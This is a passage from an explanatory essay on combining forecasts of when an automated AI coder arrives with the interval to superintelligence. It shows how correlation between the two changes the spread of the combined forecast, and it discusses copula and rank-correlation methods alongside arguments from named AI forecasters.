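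Var(T) = σX² + σD² + 2ρσXσD

Here σX is the standard deviation of the arrival date and σD is that of the interval. In the three-date example, σX² is 46.2 and σD² is 11.6. If the date and the interval are independent, the variances add to 57.8, giving a standard deviation of 7.6 years. With perfect positive dependence, the covariance term adds another 46.2, and the standard deviation is 10.2 years.

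Laboratories use this formula routinely, since a measurement often combines several uncertain readings. NIST, the US government's standards institute, publishes the general version as the law of propagation of uncertainty. That version is an approximation for most calculations because it assumes a straight-line relationship between the readings and the result. A sum is a straight-line relationship, so the formula is exact here. NIST's *Combining uncertainty components* adds that the covariance term is zero when the inputs are uncorrelated, leaving only the squares. This special case is called "root-sum-of-squares" and is easy to mistake for the whole rule.

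For Lifland's forecast, the formula helps only in understanding how the pieces interact, because the unknown tail after 2085 almost entirely determines the standard deviation.

Even with a sound standard deviation, giving a range with a known probability requires an assumption about the distribution's shape. According to NIST, the range within one standard deviation of the result contains about 68% of the probability if the distribution is roughly a bell curve. In the three-date example, assuming independence, that range runs from 2031.4 to 2046.6 and contains five of the nine dates, or 56%.

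### How much the missing term matters

The table shows how the result changes with the correlation when the standard deviation is ten years for the arrival date and three years for the interval. The last column converts each correlation into the change in the expected interval per year of delay in the earlier milestone, which is ρσD/σX assuming a linear relationship.

| ρ | Standard deviation of the later date | Change in the expected interval per year of delay |
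|---|---|---|
| +1 | 13.0 years | 3.6 months longer |
| +0.5 | 11.8 years | 1.8 months longer |
| +0.2 | 11.0 years | 0.7 months longer |
| 0 | 10.4 years | none |
| −0.15 | 10.0 years | 0.5 months shorter |
| −0.5 | 8.9 years | 1.8 months shorter |
| −1 | 7.0 years | 3.6 months shorter |

Adding an independent interval raises the standard deviation only from 10 to 10.4 years, but the interval's uncertainty matters more if it is correlated with the original forecast. A correlation of 0.5, positive or negative, changes the result by about a year and a half, three times as much as the independent interval did.

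Some algebra shows that this is typical. For small u, √(1 + u) is about 1 + u/2. Taking σX out of the square root in the variance formula and applying the approximation gives:

σT ≈ σX + σD²/(2σX) + ρσD

Adding an independent interval raises the forecast's standard deviation by about σD²/(2σX), and a correlation of ρ between the forecast and the interval raises it by about ρσD more. With σX = 10 years and σD = 3 years, the first increase is 0.45 years and the second, at a correlation of 0.5, is 1.5 years. The first shrinks with the square of σD, but the second shrinks only in proportion to σD. If σD falls to one year, the increases are 0.05 years and 0.5 years, so the second is ten times the first.

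The covariance term, which a simple conversion leaves out, is therefore larger in size than the interval's variance, which it keeps, whenever the absolute value of the correlation exceeds σD/(2σX), or 0.15 here. A correlation of that size corresponds to a change of about half a month in the interval for each year of delay, so a forecaster would need a good argument to claim that the correlation is closer to zero.

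The same threshold with a minus sign decides whether the later date is narrower than the earlier one. That happens when the variance of T is less than σX², so σD² + 2ρσXσD has to be negative, which means:

ρ < −σD/(2σX)

For the three-date example, the threshold is −0.25. The three orderings with correlations of −0.50 and −0.85 are below it, and their standard deviations are below 6.8 years. The ordering with a correlation of −0.04 is above it, and its standard deviation is 7.5 years. So a fairly weak tendency for late arrival to go with short intervals is enough to narrow the forecast. The formula can't be used to determine which way the tendency runs, because that depends on AI development.

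Measurement specialists consider it a mistake to assume zero covariance without checking. NIST tells laboratories to combine standard deviations "and covariances as appropriate". JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), the international standard in the field, warns against unjustified simplifying assumptions, such as leaving out dependencies between inputs. It also recommends checking the variance formula by propagating the full distributions, usually by Monte Carlo simulation (drawing many random cases and counting the results), and using that answer if the two disagree. When the inputs are correlated, the simulation needs a joint distribution, which gives probabilities for pairs of values. A forecaster who publishes only separate arrival and interval distributions has not supplied one.

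### When the interval matters most

The arrival date contributes most of the spread in these examples because it is more uncertain than the interval. If the earlier milestone is close and the forecaster is fairly sure when it will come, the interval contributes more. For example, if the standard deviation is one year for the date and three for the interval, the total has a standard deviation of 3.2 years under independence. Uncertainty about the date then adds only about two months to the standard deviation, so effort to improve the forecast is better spent on the interval.

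Dependence matters less in absolute terms in this situation, since it changes the later date's standard deviation by roughly ρ times the smaller of the two standard deviations. Correlations of +0.5 and −0.5 give standard deviations of 3.6 and 2.6 years for the later date. The later date's distribution also can't be narrower than the earlier date's when the interval's standard deviation is more than twice the earlier date's, because the condition above would then require an impossible correlation below −1.

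The Metaculus forecasts from October 2025 are close to this case. The middle half of the forecast is about 5.1 years wide for the date and about 10.5 years wide for the wait. If the two were independent bell curves, the middle half of the total would be √(5.1² + 10.5²), or 11.7 years, wide, so uncertainty about the date would add little more than a year. Both forecasts are strongly skewed, so this width is only a rough estimate. The skew also means that the median date for superintelligence would probably fall well after June 2030, the date given by adding the two medians.

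Once the earlier milestone has arrived, its date has a standard deviation of zero, and all the remaining uncertainty comes from the interval. When a forecaster's distribution for that date narrows as the milestone approaches, the interval's share of the variance grows, even if the forecaster learns nothing new about the interval.

### Several intervals in a row

Many forecasts pass through several milestones, for example from AC to a superhuman AI researcher, then to TED-AI and on to superintelligence. Each interval takes one convolution. The first convolution adds the first interval to the arrival date, and each later one adds the next interval to the resulting distribution. The order of the additions does not change the result. *Sums of Independent Random Variables* notes that most convolutions of continuous quantities have no neat formula, but that numerical methods work remarkably well,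 at least for bounded densities.

The median of the total also differs from the sum of the medians in a chain of stages. The difference can be calculated exactly for stages that have the same chance of ending in any month, however long they have already lasted. The length of such a stage follows an exponential distribution, so if the average is three years, the median is 2.1 years. Two such stages in a row have a median total of 5.0 years, while adding their medians gives 4.2.

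When the stages of a forecast are added together, the most uncertain stage tends to determine most of the upper end of the total. Bernhardsson combined seven independent tasks, each with a median of one week but with different amounts of uncertainty. The medians add up to 7 weeks, but the total had a median of 9.74 weeks and an average of 15.71. The most uncertain task accounted for nearly half of that average. Its 99th percentile was 104.87 weeks, and the 99th percentile for all seven tasks was only slightly higher, at 112.65. His advice to look for the most uncertain tasks instead of adding up the estimates applies equally well to a sequence of AI milestones.

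Independence makes a long chain look more certain than a short one, relative to its length. With n intervals of the same standard deviation s, and the same correlation ρ between every pair, the standard deviation of their total is:

s × √(n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

Four stages with a standard deviation of 3 years each have a total with a standard deviation of 6 years if they are independent, 9.5 years if every correlation is 0.5, and 12 years if they are perfectly correlated. Splitting an interval into many stages and treating them as independent can therefore shrink its spread without any new information. Assuming independence is risky because a cause that speeds up one stage, such as plentiful computing power, may well speed up the others.

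The number of neglected correlations also grows faster than the number of stages. An arrival date followed by four intervals has five variances but ten correlations. If the standard deviation is ten years for the date and three years for each interval, the variances add up to 136, and the standard deviation of the total is 11.7 years under independence. If every correlation were 0.5, the variance would increase by another 174 and the standard deviation would be 17.6 years.

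Positive correlations between nearby stages alone can make errors cancel much less than they would if the stages were independent. *Approximating the sum of lognormal random variables*, a guide to a statistics package, gives an example with a chain of 100 lognormal terms, each with a correlation of 0.4 with the next term and 0.1 with the one after that. From a sample, the package estimated that the chain carried as much information as about 39 independent terms. The true correlations imply a number nearer 50.

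For some distributions, the errors don't cancel at all. *Sums of Independent Random Variables* gives the example of the Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with extremely heavy tails. The average of two independent Cauchy measurements is no more accurate than either one alone. A forecaster who gives a stage a tail that heavy can't assume that errors in the other stages will offset it.

Negative dependence is more limited in a chain of stages. Two quantities can be perfectly negatively correlated, but three cannot all be perfectly negatively correlated with one another, because if the first moves opposite to the second and the second opposite to the third, the first and third move together. With four stages and equal correlations between every pair, the correlation cannot be lower than −1/3.

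## Does early arrival go with a short interval?

The spread of a converted forecast depends on the correlation between the arrival date of the automated coder (AC) and the interval from AC to superintelligence. Some causes bring AC sooner and also shorten the interval, which makes the correlation positive. Others bring AC sooner but leave more work to do afterwards, which makes it negative. Most forecasters are unsure about both kinds of cause, so arguments for either sign can be sound, and the sign depends on which kind accounts for more of the uncertainty.

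### AI that speeds up its own development

The most common argument for positive dependence is that AI helps build better AI. If it helps a lot, AC comes sooner and the period after AC is shorter.

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model includes this mechanism and measures its strength after AC with a number called b. The model tracks "uplift", which is how many times faster a company does software research with its AIs than it would with humans alone. b is the time one doubling of uplift takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. If b is below 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

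Small differences in b have large effects. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings (a thousandfold increase) then take 19 months in total if b is 0.7, and 13 years if b is 1.2.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained the two quantities behind b. One, called m, is how much research effort a company gains when its software becomes ten times as efficient, because better AIs choose better experiments. The other, β, is how much more accumulated research the company needs to make its software ten times as efficient again. Both count in factors of ten. For research effort to double, accumulated research has to grow by a factor of 2^(β/m). The effort that produces it has only doubled, so each stage takes 2^(β/m) / 2 times as long as the one before:

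b = 2^(β/m − 1)

With Lifland's median settings, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248. This gives a b of 1.2, so improvements in research taste alone would not produce an accelerating takeoff. The real takeoff would be faster than predicted from b alone, because the company also gets more computing power and better coding. The older model behind *AI 2027* had a median b of about 0.7.

In the newer model, 17% of all runs have a b below 0.7, which means their feedback is at least as strong as in the older model's median case. Among runs that reach the superhuman coder (SC) in 2027, 35% have a b that low. A run with feedback this strong is therefore about 2.6 times as likely to reach SC in 2027 as a run without it.

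The two percentages also allow a rough estimate of the correlation between the SC date and b. It would be about 0.3 to 0.4 if both followed bell curves and the 2027 runs were between the earliest 5% and the earliest 20% of all runs. That is at least twice the 0.15 threshold from the example with standard deviations of ten and three years. But b is only one ingredient of the interval, so the correlation between the SC date and the interval could be higher or lower. And 65% of the 2027 runs had weaker feedback than *AI 2027* assumed, so even in this model an early SC is far from a guarantee of a fast takeoff.

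The AI Futures Project gave two reasons for the link. First, some settings strengthen the effect of automation both before and after SC. For example, if ideas get harder to find only slowly, any speedup in research produces more progress in both periods. Second, the modellers set the simulation to correlate the speed at which AI improves at coding with the speed at which it improves at research taste. So the 35% partly reflects an assumption built into the model. Rerunning the model with that correlation set to zero and comparing the new share with 35% would show how much of the link comes from this assumption.

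The assumption is reasonable, because if extra computing power and better algorithms quickly improve one mental skill, they probably improve others too. But coding has clear tests of success and a great deal of training data, and choosing experiments has much less of either. A forecaster could therefore expect coding to improve much faster than taste in choosing experiments, with AC arriving early and a long interval after it.

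AI could speed up research in both periods, but the older model overestimated this effect before SC, partly because it ignored diminishing returns. Correcting this and related errors moved the median SC date about two years later. With a smaller speedup before SC, uncertainty about the speedup moves the SC date less, so this link between the periods should also be weaker.

### Harder AI arrives later and takes longer

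Uncertainty about how hard advanced AI is to build also produces positive dependence, and this argument doesn't depend on a detailed model of AI research. If AI capable of everything is easy to build, it comes early and the steps between partial and full automation are small, whereas if it is hard to build, it comes late and those steps can be large.

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) gives numerical estimates of this relationship. Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measured takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The table compares his probabilities for takeoff length, given that AGI arrives by 2100, under two median guesses for the computation needed to train AGI with 2020 algorithms.

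| Takeoff shorter than | Median requirement of 10^36 operations | Median requirement of 10^31 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 90% |

The lower requirement also means an earlier date, since companies reach 10^31 operations long before they reach 10^36. Davidson said his probabilities were not robust, and AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, but the comparison between the columns doesn't depend on the exact values. He also found it hard to get a takeoff longer than ten years from his model without assuming a requirement of at least 10^38 operations. So in his framework, very long intervals occur almost entirely when AGI is very hard to build and therefore arrives late.

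His interval ends at AGI, while a conversion from AC to superintelligence starts near AGI. His argument still applies if the difficulty of reaching AC is evidence about the difficulty of going beyond it. It probably is, though perhaps weaker evidence, because by then the AIs would be doing the research.

### Slower growth in computing power

Lifland told AXRP that he expects the growth of AI companies' computing power and research staff to slow a lot in the 2030s. A takeoff that starts in 2028 would then have faster-growing resources behind it than one that starts in 2040. Davidson argued similarly in 2023 that much recent progress came from devoting a larger fraction of the world's chips to training AI, which cannot continue indefinitely, and that chips themselves may improve more slowly as designers approach physical limits. He thought both problems were more likely if AI took a long time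 to develop.

One test of this link began with an unexpected result in the AI Futures Project's model. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, was changing a setting that determines whether each doubling of the length of coding task AI can handle comes more easily than the last. He expected it to affect only the date of AC, but the interval from AC to superintelligence also changed, from 2.7 years when the setting was 0.90 to more than four years when it was 1.00. One of the model's authors guessed that the setting affected the interval only by delaying AC, and checked this by delaying AC in other ways to see whether the interval came out the same.

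| Change to the settings | AC | Superintelligence | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings get easier more slowly (0.99) | January 2040 | March 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| Current doubling time raised to 9.5 months | December 2039 | February 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| Highest requirement for AC, doublings at 0.95 | July 2038 | August 2042 | 4 years 1 month |
| The same, with a doubling time of 6 months | August 2040 | November 2044 | 4 years 3 months |

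The interval was nearly the same whichever settings delayed AC. If Kwa's 0.90 setting put AC near the end of 2030, as the model's central case did at the time, the interval grew by about a year and a half over a delay of about nine years, or about two months per year of delay. With standard deviations of ten years for the AC date and three for the interval, that slope alone would imply a correlation of a little over 0.5.

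The author then qualified the explanation, noting that the changed settings also affect how efficiently AI does each coding task when AC arrives, which could lengthen the interval too. The author guessed that slower growth in computing power mattered more, but said that checking this would take more work. The agreement between the four rows can't settle which effect mattered more. All the settings act through a single quantity, the level of capability that AC requires, so the rows would agree under either explanation. A better test would keep that level fixed and change only the future growth of computing power.

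The effect may also be smaller in reality than in the model, which does not include AI that designs chips, builds chip factories or speeds up the economy in general. All of these could make computing power grow faster again once AC exists. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its model therefore gives too low a probability to takeoffs of less than ten years. Largely for this reason, Lifland put the chance of a takeoff under three years at 60%, compared with the model's 43%. This correction matters most for late arrivals, because that is when computing power grows slowly in the model.

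### Late arrival and a large stock of computers

Kokotajlo's model links early arrival with a short interval, but he doubted the link when he published his forecast. Part of him thought that a late takeoff "should be extremely fast", because by then the world would have accumulated a vast amount of computing power, and the first methods to reach the milestone would probably use it inefficiently.

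The amount of computing power matters because a company can run copies of an AI on the computers that trained it. Suppose a company uses a hundred times as much computation for training and, following a common rule of thumb, makes the model ten times bigger and trains it on ten times as much data. If training takes the same number of weeks, the company needs a hundred times as many chips. Each copy of the model needs ten times as many chips to run, so the company can run ten times as many copies. So the later AC arrives, the more artificial researchers the company has on the first day. If the first AC is inefficient, those researchers can also find many easy ways to reduce the computation it needs, which allows still more copies.

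This is consistent with the idea that growth will slow. In the 2030s companies might have a very large stock of computers that is growing slowly. The large stock would shorten the interval, while the slow growth would lengthen it. The model's results depend on growth having the larger effect, and Kokotajlo wasn't sure that it does.

The interval after a late AC depends largely on how AC comes about. If companies get there by improving today's methods for another ten or fifteen years, they will already have found most of the easy improvements. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave the extreme case of an AI that would speed up research enormously today but would make very little progress near the limits of what algorithms can do. But if today's methods stall and a new one suddenly reaches AC, nobody will have optimised the new method yet, and the computers accumulated by then will be available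 to do it. Kokotajlo's objection is strongest in this second case. A forecaster who attributes most of the late half of the distribution to new methods should expect short intervals there.

A large stock of computers would also make very late arrivals less likely. Davidson estimated that if nobody could train AGI by about 2035, there would be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best AIs of the time. Companies could use them to get better results from weaker systems, for example by generating many answers and picking the best. Under his central guess about how hard AGI is, he thought this alone could easily bring it forward by five years, and by more if AGI was harder. The stock would therefore affect the arrival date before it affected the interval.

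### When the difficulty is fixed

An older argument gives negative dependence. *For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines*, a blog post, credits it to Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris, two AI safety researchers. By Christiano's definition, a takeoff is gradual if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a gradual takeoff, useful AI exists well before AGI. It earns money, attracts investment and researchers, and speeds up AI research directly. In a sudden takeoff, AI is not very useful until just before AGI, so research goes more slowly. If the amount of research needed is the same, the gradual world reaches AGI first.

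In Davidson's model, with the difficulty of AGI fixed, shortening the time from 20% automation to full automation by two years delayed full automation by three years. This means that 20% automation came five years later. The link between later arrival and a shorter interval is therefore stronger when a conversion starts at 20% automation than the three-year delay suggests.

Readers of the blog post raised several objections. One was that extra usefulness brings no extra speed if investors are already spending as much as researchers can absorb, because the sudden world then gets the same resources as the gradual one. Another was that fixing the difficulty of AGI doesn't settle which world reaches it first. In the commenter's illustration, a forecaster first assumes that both worlds would reach AGI in ten years, then allows for the boost from useful early systems. The gradual world's date moves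 to five years from now, so it reaches AGI first. If the forecaster instead assumes that both worlds would reach an AI "halfway" to AGI in ten years, AGI follows at once in the sudden world and five years later in the gradual one. The boost then brings the gradual world's halfway AI forward to five years from now and its AGI to twelve and a half, so the sudden world reaches AGI first.

The commenter and the post disagree about the date of AGI, but this matters less for a conversion than it seems to, because both pair an early halfway milestone with a long interval. In the second version, the gradual world gets its halfway AI five years earlier than the sudden world, and its interval is seven and a half years longer. The first version also has early halfway systems and a longer interval in the gradual world.

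The argument applies less clearly to the interval from AC to superintelligence. It explains why slow, visible progress before a milestone makes the milestone come sooner. To extend it to this interval, a forecaster has to assume that progress also stays slow after AC. That is plausible if the slow pace comes from a lasting feature of AI research, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, but less plausible if AC itself changes the pace.

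The blog post also concedes that someone who thinks every improvement in AI is hard can consistently expect a gradual takeoff a long time from now, while someone who thinks very little capability is needed to set off explosive growth can consistently expect a sudden one soon. These people disagree about difficulty, which the argument holds fixed. So the dependence between arrival date and interval length can be negative at every level of difficulty and still be positive overall.

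A small example with four equally likely cases shows this:

| Difficulty of advanced AI | AC arrives | Interval | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2028 | 2 years | 2030 |
| Low | 2030 | 1 year | 2031 |
| High | 2036 | 5 years | 2041 |
| High | 2038 | 4 years | 2042 |

Within each level of difficulty, the later arrival has the shorter interval, so the correlation is −1. But across all four cases it is +0.84, because the difference between low and high difficulty is much larger than the differences within each level.

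A forecaster who is very unsure how hard AI is to build should therefore lean towards positive dependence. A range as wide as Lifland's for AC is hard to explain except by doubt about difficulty and about how fast the inputs to research will grow. Someone who thinks AC will almost certainly arrive within three years has already settled most of the question of difficulty. Their remaining uncertainty is closer to the comparison within one level of difficulty, where the link may be weak or negative. A forecaster's correlation can change sign as the milestone gets nearer, so an estimate made years earlier may no longer apply.

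### Links through human decisions

The choices of companies and governments can also make the interval depend on the arrival date. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, another blog post, gives a reason to expect a slower takeoff if AGI comes soon, which would be a negative dependence between the arrival date and the interval. When the post appeared, only a few companies, all of them Western, were building the most advanced AI, and they could agree to go slowly more easily than a larger group that included Chinese companies. A late takeoff would be harder to slow down if stronger commercial incentives, lower barriers to entry or departing staff increased the number of companies over time.

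Regulation can have the opposite effect, because restrictions that begin before AC and stay in place delay AC and lengthen the interval. A forecast that allows for slowdowns should account for both coordination and regulation, whose effects may well cancel out. A conversion of full-speed dates such as the AI Futures Project's should leave both out.

### Loosely defined milestones

Negative dependence can also come solely from how the earlier milestone is defined. Suppose a forecaster is certain that AI will fully automate coding in 2030 and that superintelligence will follow in 2032. She also forecasts a vaguer event, such as the first AI that people will call "AGI", and thinks 2027, 2028 and 2029 are equally likely. The interval from that event to superintelligence is then five, four or three years, so its correlation with the event's date is −1.

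She was certain that superintelligence would arrive in 2032. Adding her two distributions as though they were independent would give a range of 2030 to 2034, with only a one-in-three chance of 2032.

More generally, suppose the loose marker comes L years before a strict milestone, and L is independent of both the strict date and the interval after it. Using the marker instead of the strict milestone then lowers the covariance between date and interval by the variance of L, because each extra year of lead makes the date a year earlier and the interval a year longer.

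Suppose the strict date has a standard deviation of three years, the interval after it two years, and the marker's lead over it two years, all independent. The marker's date then has a standard deviation of 3.6 years and the interval from the marker 2.8 years, with a correlation of −0.39 between them. Treating them as independent gives a standard deviation of 4.6 years for the superintelligence date instead of the correct 3.6, because the uncertainty about the lead is counted twice, once in the marker's date and once in the interval, when it should cancel out.

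The size of the error depends on how vague the marker is. The error is small for AC. If two forecasters could disagree by up to a year about whether AC had arrived, with every lead between zero and one year equally likely, the variance of the lead would be 0.08 squared years. For a term like "AGI", or the "weakly general" AI in the Metaculus question, the lead could easily vary by several years. Anyone who starts from a marker like that should expect a negative contribution to the correlation, even if they believe all the arguments for positive dependence. Choosing a stricter milestone is usually easier than estimating the correction.

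### One person's beliefs and many people's

The arguments so far concern the beliefs of one forecaster. Whether people who give early dates also give short intervals is a separate question, because the link between date and interval across forecasters can differ from the link within any one forecaster's beliefs.

In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes a group of people who expect AGI very soon but do not worry much about catastrophe. She suspects that they also expect AI to take a very long time to transform the physical world. She then imagines that AI automates all the intellectual work of scientists in mid-2028. People who agreed on that date could still disagree about what would follow. Some would expect centuries' worth of new technology within months, others would expect it to take years, and sceptics would expect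 research to go modestly faster or keep its old pace.

If many people hold the sceptical view, early dates go with long intervals across the population. But the sceptics don't think that an early AGI causes a long interval or is evidence for one, and they would presumably expect a long interval after a late AGI too. Cotra also points out that people with the very shortest timelines are disproportionately likely to use a mild definition of AGI, which exaggerates the length of the takeoff they expect. Part of the pattern among sceptics is therefore the loose-marker effect again, this time between people who use the same word for different events. She thinks that in reality a slower takeoff probably means a later date for automated science, which is positive dependence.

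Comparing Kokotajlo with Lifland gives the opposite pattern. In December 2025 Kokotajlo expected AC about two and a half years earlier than Lifland did, and his median interval to superintelligence was also shorter. Two forecasters who share a model are a tiny sample, but they show that whether an earlier forecast goes with a shorter interval depends on which forecasters are compared.

Which link between date and interval matters for a conversion depends on whose forecast it is. Someone converting Lifland's date needs only the link that Lifland believes in. Someone converting a pooled forecast, which averages many people's distributions, also needs the link across forecasters. Suppose one forecaster expects AC in 2029 and an average interval of two years, with a standard deviation of one year for each. Another expects 2037 and six years, with a standard deviation of two years for each. Both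 treat the date and the interval as independent. If their forecasts are pooled with equal weight, the correlation between date and interval is +0.73, entirely because the two forecasters disagree. A reader who doesn't know which of them to believe should have that correlation too, because learning that AC came in 2028 would be strong evidence that the first forecaster was right about the interval.

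Lifland's published medians roughly indicate what link he sees between the date and the interval. If his December date and interval were independent, his median for superintelligence would be early 2038, and under complete positive dependence it would be mid-2034. In the AXRP interview, he gave medians of 2032 for AC and two years for the interval, with an 80th percentile of ten years or a bit more for the interval, and said his median for superintelligence was probably 2036. Curves refitted to the interview figures give a median in the second half of 2037 under independence and about 2038 under complete negative dependence. His 2036 is earlier than both, so he seems to believe in some positive dependence, which his model also includes. However, he was quoting whole years from memory, so a difference of a year or two could be rounding.

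No survey seems to have published both the date and the interval for each respondent. The Metaculus questions drew different groups of forecasters, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the date of AGI but not for the time from there to superintelligence. Even if a survey published both answers, they would mainly show whether people who expect an earlier date also tend to expect a shorter interval. Finding the link within one person's beliefs would require asking each respondent for the interval twice, once supposing that AC arrives in 2028 and once supposing that it arrives in 2036. Someone who answered two years and three years would expect the interval to grow by a month and a half for each year of delay.

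## Building the dependence into the calculation

Forecasters almost never publish a joint distribution of the date and the interval, so whoever converts a forecast has to supply the link between them. The method depends on what is available, which may be a forecaster who will answer more questions, two published distributions, the runs of a model, or several people's forecasts. Sometimes there is no information about the link.

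### Asking for the interval at several dates

The most direct method is for the forecaster to pick an early, a middle and a late date from her arrival distribution for the automated coder (AC), then give a separate interval distribution for each. She should treat each date as evidence about how hard AI is to build. If she learned that AC had arrived in 2028, she would conclude that AI was easier to build than she had thought. She would have much less evidence about the difficulty if she imagined that a company had forced AC into existence by 2028 with a huge budget, and she might choose a different interval.

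Suppose she thinks AC equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2032 or 2040. Her average interval to superintelligence is two years after the first date, three after the second and five after the third, with standard deviations of one, two and three years. Each year of delay therefore adds a quarter of a year to the interval. If b is that slope, and the relation between date and interval is a straight line, the variance of the later date is:

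Var(T) = (1 + b)²σX² + average conditional variance

The first term is the variance from not knowing when AC will arrive, including the date's effect on the interval. The second is the variance that would remain if she knew the date. In this example σX² is 24.9 and b is 0.25, so the first term is 38.9. The second term is the average of 1, 4 and 9, or 4.7. The total is 43.6, which gives a standard deviation of 6.6 years. If she had given a single interval distribution with the same overall spread, and a reader had added it as though it were independent of the date, the standard deviation would have been 5.6 years.

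With a negative slope the first term shrinks, and at b = −1 it disappears, because each year of delay shortens the interval by a year. This describes a forecaster who is sure of the date of superintelligence but unsure when people will start using the word "AGI".

A simulation can draw an arrival date, interpolate between her three answers to get an interval distribution for that date, and draw the interval from that distribution, so it doesn't need the straight line.

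She can check her answers against each other. If she gives a 50% chance of an interval under one year after an early AC, 30% after a middling one and 10% after a late one, and she considers the three dates equally likely, her overall chance has to be 30%. If she has separately said 45%, she needs to revise at least one of these numbers.

The drawback of this method is that the forecaster has to give nine answers instead of three, with three percentiles for each of three dates. People also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. GAO's *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide*, written by the US government's audit office for people who estimate the cost of large public projects, reports that experts identify at best 70% of the possible range. One remedy it describes is to treat an expert's minimum and maximum as the 15th and 85th percentiles. If the forecaster said the interval after an early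 AC would be between one and four years, a lognormal fitted that way would put 90% of the probability between eight months and six years.

Still, this method is preferable when you can ask the forecaster or are making the forecast yourself. It also focuses effort on the interval after an early AC, which largely determines the chance of very early superintelligence.

### Joining two published distributions

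Someone working from publications usually has one distribution for the date and one for the interval, and can't ask the forecasters how the two are related. The usual approach is to keep both distributions unchanged and impose a correlation between them.

When quantities are skewed, a few extreme values, such as Lifland's arrival dates after 2085, can dominate the correlation used so far, ρ. A rank correlation replaces each value with its rank, from earliest to latest or shortest to longest, and correlates the ranks. The result is the same whether the latest arrival in a simulation is 2100 or 3000.

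Iman and Conover (1980), in *Risk Methodology for Geologic Disposal of Radioactive Waste*, described a way to impose a rank correlation on any set of distributions. The method draws each quantity separately and then changes only which values are paired, so each distribution stays exactly the same. They were helping to model how radioactive material might escape from a store in bedded salt, where the time before groundwater reached the waste was related to the properties of the surrounding rock. The method became widely known through a journal version, *A distribution-free approach to inducing rank correlation among input variables* (1982).

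A simplified version has five cases and a target of 0.6. The arrival dates are ranked 1 to 5, and a second column holds the same five numbers in random order. Each case's score is 0.6 times its date rank plus 0.8 times its number in the second column, where 0.8 is √(1 − 0.6²). The five intervals (0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 13 years) then go to the cases in order of score.

| AC arrives | Rank | Shuffled number | Score | Interval assigned |
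|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 4 | 3.8 | 1 year |
| 2029 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 years |
| 2032 | 3 | 3 | 4.2 | 2 years |
| 2038 | 4 | 5 | 6.4 | 13 years |
| 2055 | 5 | 2 | 4.6 | 5 years |

The rank correlation of the finished pairs is 0.8, well above the target, because five cases are too few to match it closely. The full method also corrects for accidental correlation in the shuffled columns. When Iman and Conover tested it a hundred times with a target of 0.75, the average result was 0.72 with 15 draws and 0.74 with 100, and the standard deviation fell from 0.06 to 0.01. A simulation with thousands of draws matches the target closely. SAS's *Simulate correlated variables by using the Iman-Conover transformation* (2021) adds that the method is meant for continuous variables, so it is better to draw dates as decimals than as whole years, which produce many ties.

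A copula does the same job with a formula that takes a percentile of the date and a percentile of the interval and returns the probability that both quantities fall below them. For the two medians, that probability is 25% if the date and interval are independent, 50% if early dates always go with short intervals, and 0% if early dates always go with long ones. Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that every joint distribution of two quantities can be written as their two separate distributions combined by a copula, a theorem that Zhang and Richardson (2024) restate in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*. So a converter can keep Lifland's two distributions and vary only the copula.

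The most common choice is the Gaussian copula, which borrows its dependence from a pair of correlated bell curves. To run it, draw two independent values z₁ and z₂ from a standard bell curve, and compute z₃ = r z₁ + √(1 − r²) z₂. Put z₁ into the formula for Lifland's arrival date, and make the interval e^(0.74 + 1.41 z₃) years. For a rank correlation of 0.3, r is 0.31, and for 0.5 it is 0.52. The results for his fitted curves are:

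| Rank correlation | Median date of superintelligence | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | mid-2038 | 0% |
| −0.3 | late 2038 | 15% |
| 0 | early 2038 | 20% |
| +0.3 | early 2037 | 24% |
| +0.5 | mid-2036 | 27% |
| +1 | mid-2034 | 33% |

Moderate correlations move the early chance by several percentage points and the median by a year or two.

This method's weakness is that a single number doesn't determine the shape of the relationship. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, warn risk analysts that they learn rather little from a correlation coefficient unless they also know the form of the dependence. Suppose that AI is either easy or hard to build, that the earlier half of Lifland's dates goes with the shorter half of his intervals, and that within each half the later dates go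 with the shorter intervals. The dependence is then negative at each level of difficulty but positive overall. The rank correlation is exactly 0.5, yet the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2030 is 38%, compared with 27% from the Gaussian copula. The pairing is artificially neat, but the difference is large enough to justify looking at the early pairs in a simulation before trusting its output.

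### Choosing the correlation

People who estimate the cost of weapons and spacecraft face a similar problem. They add up the costs of many components, each with its own distribution, and a contractor who is slow at building one component is probably slow at building the others. GAO tells them never to ignore this correlation, because if the costs are drawn independently, high costs for some components offset low costs for others and the total looks more certain than it is. Its rule of thumb is that a nominal correlation is better than none. The handbook that the Defense Department and NASA use recommends 0.3 as a default, and GAO notes that academic papers have suggested 0.25, 0.45 or 0.63.

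These defaults are a fallback for when the correlation can't be measured. Thomas (2013), a presentation on the *Joint Cost Schedule Risk and Uncertainty Handbook*, puts measuring it first. Cost estimators can often do this because they have records of past projects, but nobody has records of past automated coders. The sign is also less certain for AI milestones than for one contractor's costs, since a vague starting milestone pushes the correlation down. A value of 0.3 is therefore a placeholder for "probably positive, and not very strong". It happens to fit the balance of the arguments about takeoff, but the cost estimators' experience is not evidence for using it here.

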